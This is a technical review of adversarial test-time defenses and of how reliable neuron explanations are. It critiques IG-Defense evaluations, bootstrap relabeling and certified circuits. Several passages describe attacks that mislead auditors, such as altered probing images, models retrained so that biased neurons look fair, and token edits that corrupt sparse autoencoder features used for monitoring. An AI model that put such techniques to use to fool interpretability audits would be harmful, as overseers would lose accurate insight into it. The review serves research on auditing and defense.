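| Leave-one-out mask, no noise | 85.33 | 58.59 | 56.12 |
| Leave-one-out mask and noise | 85.17 | 59.61 | 57.88 |

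The noise and the ranked mask improve the worst case only when combined. Masks that keep random neurons bring no gain even with noise, so the ranking matters.

Without noise, the CLIP-based mask raises AutoAttack accuracy by 2.8 points but doesn't make the model more robust, because altered images computed on the base model still fool it. Part of the AutoAttack gains on all three datasets may also not reflect added robustness, so the worst-case figures are a better measure of it.

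The worst-case accuracy of 57.88 percent for the leave-one-out version of this model conflicts with Kulkarni and Weng's appendix, which lists the accuracy under each of the nine attacks. One transfer attack alone reduces the accuracy to 57.32 percent. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under any one attack, so one of these two figures must be wrong. If 57.32 is right, the gain is at most 1.20 points instead of 1.76. The result for the CLIP-based ranking, 57.46, is consistent with its accuracy under each attack.

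### Possible gradient masking

Transfer attacks, which ignore the defense, were stronger against IG-Defense than attacks aimed at the defended model. With the CLIP-based ranking on the TRADES-AWP model, the best transfer attack left 57.53 percent accuracy, while AutoAttack aimed at the defended model left 60.26 percent. Kulkarni and Weng report the same pattern for the other test-time defenses they examined. This pattern suggests gradient masking, because an attacker who can see the whole defense should do at least as well as one who ignores it.

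They ran several checks, mostly on the DAJAT model, and concluded that the gradients are reliable:

- AutoAttack with more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by less than one point, compared with nine points for SODEF.
- Square, an attack that uses no gradients, left about 62 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 for AutoAttack.
- Attacks with many steps did better than attacks with one.
- Raising ε to 32/255 brought accuracy below 1 percent.
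- Plots of the loss around an image were smooth.

These results rule out the crudest forms of gradient masking, but they don't explain why transfer attacks did better. The comparison with Square is also less reassuring because noise can disrupt attacks that rely on repeated queries. The search that uses only the predicted class lowered one base model's accuracy from 80.2 to 56.7 percent, but the defended version stayed at 79.8 percent, nearly its accuracy on unaltered images.

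The low temperature may be part of the reason. Kulkarni and Weng say that their soft mask lets gradients flow from the second run back to the first. But at a temperature of 0.01, when the leading class is ahead by 0.5, the runner-up gets a weight of about e⁻⁵⁰. The gradient through the guess is then practically zero, so the attack gets no information about how to change the guess. However, they found nearly the same gains at every temperature from 0.0001 to 0.1, which weakens this explanation because the same lead would leave a usable gradient at 0.1.

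The nine attacks also omit an obvious one, which is to alter an image to fool the noisy first run and then give it to the complete defense. All six transfer attacks were computed on the base model without noise. The version with noise and no mask is essentially that first run, and its worst-case accuracy was 56.14 percent, so attacks can make the first run's guess wrong almost as often as they fool the base model. Kulkarni and Weng themselves say that masking doesn't help when the guess is wrong. Most of the gain of 1.3 to 1.8 points might therefore disappear under this attack, although with fresh noise the defense would still classify some of the images correctly.

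Other defenses have lost far more under attacks designed for them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) traced severe gradient masking to that defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions. Adaptive attacks reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62 to 11 percent. *ATAC* (2025) describes a test-time defense for CLIP that kept 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a standard attack but 6 percent under an adaptive attack that its designers built. IG-Defense can't fall that far, because its base models are already robust, but it is unclear whether it makes them any more robust.

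### Later tests and the RobustBench records

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a paper by researchers outside the lab, tested IG-Defense against an attack computed with CLIP. Test-time defenses reduced the attack's success but could also lower accuracy on unaltered images. With IG-Defense, that accuracy fell from 93.0 to 85.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2 to 52.3 percent on ImageNet, far larger losses than Kulkarni and Weng measured. The difference is probably due to the base models, since accuracies of 93.0 and 76.2 percent are typical of ordinary training, whereas the lab used adversarially trained models. Adding IG-Defense to an ordinary classifier would therefore probably reduce its accuracy considerably.

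Other test-time defenses avoid the guess. *Robust Feature Inference* (2024) restricts a trained model to the combinations of features that attacks disturb least. This is a one-time change, so classification takes no longer than before. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the image slightly in several directions, realigns the resulting features and averages them. This method also works for tasks without classes, such as estimating depth, where neurons can't be ranked by class.

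Defenses that learn during training which channels to suppress have a mixed record. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compared several on an adversarially trained ResNet18. CAS and CIFS, which suppress channels, raised accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent from 49.1 percent to 50.0 and 51.3 percent. Under AutoAttack, both scored slightly below the 44.3 percent that the model reached without them. Their own module scales channels down instead of removing them, and it reached 47.3 percent under AutoAttack. They avoided selecting the top k activations for each image because that step has no usable gradient, and an earlier defense based on it turned out to rely on gradient masking. IG-Defense selects its top k neurons in advance, so this problem arises only in the step where the guess determines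 which selection to use.

Kulkarni and Weng evaluated their defense by the standards of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores robust classifiers with AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the highest scores on the leaderboard are 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10, 44.78 percent on CIFAR-100 and 62.12 percent on ImageNet, and the newest model dates from 2024. The best AutoAttack accuracies with IG-Defense are 60.70 percent on CIFAR-10, 35.69 percent on CIFAR-100 and 37.36 percent on ImageNet.

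All three records belong to models modified after training with the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024). It computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images. When the model is in use, the method replaces any value close to the mean with the mean, which blocks small changes there and lets larger ones through. It needs no class guess or ranking. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet. Each gain is smaller than the average gain of IG-Defense with the leave-one-out ranking on the same dataset. The models already scored 73.71, 42.67 and 59.56 percent before the change, so nearly all of their lead over the lab's models comes from the base models. Gradient masking is a concern here too, because the gradient is zero wherever the method substitutes the mean.

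## 2025 and 2026: When a neuron's label can be trusted

Even untampered probing images are only a sample, and another sample might lead to a different label. Ge Yan, Tuomas Oikarinen and Weng studied this problem in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. They asked whether a label describes the neuron's behavior beyond the probing images, which they call faithfulness, and whether another probing dataset would produce the same label, which they call stability.

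### Labeling as learning in reverse

To label an existing neuron, a computer searches for a concept that matches it, much as in ordinary training it searches for a network that matches correct answers supplied by people. Both searches pick whichever candidate does best on a limited sample, so Yan and colleagues could adapt standard results about learning for neuron labels.

Their theory builds on *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which puts many ways of evaluating neuron explanations into one mathematical framework. Each image has one number for the neuron's activation and another for the presence of a concept, and a similarity score measures how well the two agree across images. The measured score uses only the probing images, while the true score uses the whole population of images they come from.

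Suppose that measured and true scores differ by at most r for every concept. If ĉ is the concept the method chooses and c* is the one with the highest true score, then

true(ĉ) ≥ measured(ĉ) − r ≥ measured(c*) − r ≥ true(c*) − 2r

The middle step holds because the method chooses the concept with the highest measured score. The chosen concept therefore falls short of the best one by at most 2r.

The size of r depends on the similarity score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, either because both are present or because both are absent. For n images, |C| candidate concepts and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is

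r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, ln(2,000/0.05) is about 10.6, so r is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023, and the shortfall is at most about 0.046. Using 20,000 concepts instead of 1,000 raises r only to 0.026, but halving r takes four times as many images.

An accuracy shortfall of 0.046 can still mean a useless label when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active on 2 percent of images, a concept that matches it perfectly scores 1.00, and a concept that never appears scores 0.98. The difference of 0.02 is within the bound, so the method could choose the second concept. Ruling out even that mistake would take about 53,000 images.

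Scores that ignore the many images where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive need more data. Recall is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. If 100 of the 10,000 images show the concept, only those 100 count, and r rises to about 0.23. IoU has the same problem because it uses only images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. The bound doesn't apply directly to Network Dissection, whose IoU counts pixels, because neighboring pixels are not independent samples.

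Yan and colleagues simulated neurons and 1,000 concepts with known true scores. The shortfall shrank roughly as 1/√n, as the theory predicts. For real neurons, they compared CLIP-Dissect's labels from probing datasets of four sizes and judged that more images gave more accurate labels, but showed only a few examples.

### Relabeling with resampled images

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues propose a procedure they call Bootstrap Explanation, which works with any labeling method.

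1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. On average, about 37 percent of the original images are left out.
2. Label the neuron using the new set. Repeat both steps until there are 100 labels.
3. Count how often each label appears. Starting with the most frequent, add labels to a list until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

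If 70 runs give "bus", 20 give "truck", 6 give "van" and 4 give other labels, the list is "bus", "truck" and "van". A long list is a sign that a single label is unreliable.

The table shows averages for three image networks.

| Network | Share of runs with the most frequent label: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
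| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

Network Dissection's labels are more consistent across runs on ResNet-50, possibly because it uses the location of each concept in the image. On ConvNeXt-Base, the other method's labels are more consistent. Consistent labels can still be wrong, since a method that labeled every neuron "bus" would give the same labels in all 100 runs.

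The procedure can require little extra computation because the network has to process the images only once. With 1,198 concepts, 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect added about 30 percent to the computing time. With 20,000 words, the resampling took longer than computing the activations.

### A gap in the coverage theorem

Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the list contains the best concept. They assume that this concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. The bound uses p, the probability that a single run misses the best concept, and treats the 100 runs as independent trials.

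The following objections come from an analysis of the version dated December 19, 2025, and the paper doesn't discuss them. The more serious one is that the runs are not independent. The value of p applies to images freshly drawn from the true distribution, but all 100 resamples come from one dataset. If that dataset clearly favors "truck" over "bus", most resamples will too. Suppose 5 percent of datasets are this misleading. If 100 datasets were collected separately, it is extremely unlikely that most would be misleading. With 100 resamples of one dataset, the risk that most are misleading is about 5 percent, and more runs don't reduce it.

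The theorem would therefore need independent probing datasets. A researcher with a very large collection could divide it into parts that share no images, but labels from these smaller parts would be less reliable. The resampling counts still measure how much a label depends on which images were in the collection.

The formulas are also inconsistent, because the theorem and the last line of its proof swap p and 1 − p. For a list that covers 95 of 100 runs and p = 0.05, the theorem's formula guarantees 44 percent coverage and the proof's guarantees almost none. If the runs were independent, a much stronger guarantee would be justified. A best concept that is missing from the list can have ranked first in at most 5 runs, so at least 95 runs must have ranked the wrong concept first, which is almost impossible at p = 0.05.

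### Why the guarantees don't stop the 2023 attack

The bound on faithfulness assumes that the probing images are independent draws from the true distribution. An attacker who alters the images to mislead breaks this assumption. Adding more images altered in the same way would only bring the measured scores closer to the wrong values.

Resampling doesn't help either, because it reproduces the alterations. In the attack that changed unit 191's label from "bus" to "bed", a resample would contain about as many altered images as the dataset, 2,532 on average and almost always between 2,380 and 2,680. Unless "bed" had scored only slightly higher than "bus", most runs would return "bed", and an auditor might take that agreement as evidence that the label is reliable.

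The same limit applies without an attacker. Resampling one collection of photographs can't show that another collection would produce a different label, as one did for Ramaswamy and colleagues' "pool-table" neuron. An auditor who gathers images independently comes closer to meeting the bound's assumption, but that doesn't help if the company has altered the network.

### Altering the model instead of the images

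Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) that whoever supplies a model can change which images activate its neurons most. By retraining AlexNet, they replaced all the original top images for its last convolutional layer, and accuracy fell by less than half a percent, to 56.2 percent. Unlike the attack from Weng's lab, this one changed a whole layer at once and didn't require control of the auditor's images.

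Nanfack and colleagues considered a similar auditor, whom a company could mislead by making the top images of a biased model's neurons look fair while the model's predictions remain unfair. They studied top images, not the output of labeling methods, but MILAN's descriptions depend on the top images, so the descriptions would probably change too.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports a comparable result for feature visualizations, which are artificial images computed to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The altered model produced a misleading image and kept most of its accuracy. The paper also explains that such attacks are hard to judge if the retraining preserves only accuracy, because the model may now work differently and the new explanation could be correct. Gradient Slingshots is therefore designed to preserve the model's internal activations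 as well.

The 2025 bound can hold for an altered model, because it compares the label only with the activations of the network the auditor receives. It can't reveal that a company has moved the suspicious behavior into activations the similarity score ignores. Methods that look only at a neuron's strongest responses are the most vulnerable to this, since weaker responses can still influence the prediction.

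### Language-model features and concept bottlenecks

In language models, researchers often explain sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that translates the model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Yan and colleagues say their theory also covers these features.

Li and colleagues tested whether replacing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word) could change which features are active. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination of model and dataset. In most settings, the attack succeeded without changing the language model's own activations much. In one example, replacing a token doubled the overlap between the active features of two unrelated texts. They concluded that these features might be unsuitable for monitoring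 and oversight without further processing.

Some of the texts were headlines of only 5 to 10 tokens, in which one new word can change the meaning, so some change in the features would be appropriate. The attack had little effect on the language model, which suggests that much of the fragility lies in the autoencoder. The attack doesn't change the features' labels, but it makes them misleading for one text. A guarantee like the 2025 bound can't rule this out, because it concerns average agreement over many inputs.

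Concept bottleneck models first score named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then compute the class from those scores alone, so the explanation is part of the prediction. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) found that small changes to the concept scores could change the predictions of such a model trained on 15 bird species. A new training method appeared to solve the problem. According to the abstract, it raised the change needed to alter a prediction from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2 percent.

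Those two results come from different settings. Accuracy fell from 72.2 to 70.2 percent where the change needed to alter a prediction was 14.3, and to 61.6 percent where it was about 4,250. The 4,250 also can't be a real distance between concept scores, because the model has 312 scores between 0 and 1, and two sets of them can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If a model assigns different classes to different images, a change of at most 17.7 is enough to change any of its predictions. Sridhar's results are therefore good evidence that the weakness exists but give little support for the defense.

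In April 2026, Weng co-organized *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop on interpretability, robustness and safety. That year, researchers elsewhere used an image generator from her lab to test concept bottlenecks. The generator has a layer of named concepts, so a researcher can switch a concept on or off and produce the corresponding image.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this tool to compare a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier. On bird images, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often than the classifier at every strength of random change, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference for images with five switched concepts was statistically significant. On a dataset with ten broader classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues concluded that a bottleneck changes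 where a model is sensitive but doesn't make it robust in general.

### A guarantee against edited datasets

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds even when an adversary chooses the changes to a dataset. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to account for one behavior, such as recognizing crocodiles. Researchers find this circuit by running the network on crocodile images, and swapping a few of the images can change which neurons they select.

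Anani and colleagues repeat the search 1,000 times, each time leaving out every image with probability q. They include a neuron if more than a share τ of the runs select it and exclude it if more than τ reject it. Otherwise the neuron counts as undecided and stays out of the circuit. With 99.9 percent confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln q, rounded down,

images can't reverse any of the decisions. With their usual settings for image networks, q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the result is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image.

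On ImageNet, the certified circuits used about a third of the network and classified 95 percent of images correctly, while ordinary circuits used 70 percent of the network and classified 83 percent correctly. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent. This may be why the circuits did better than the complete network, which scored 78 percent.

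The guarantee covers which neurons belong to a circuit, not their labels. The same kind of voting could probably be applied to labels, but it would be hard to protect against an attack as large as the one on unit 191. To protect against 2,532 replaced images, each run would have to leave out at least 99.97 percent of the dataset, even with τ close to 1. Each run would then have to label the neuron from about 17 of Broden's 63,296 images.
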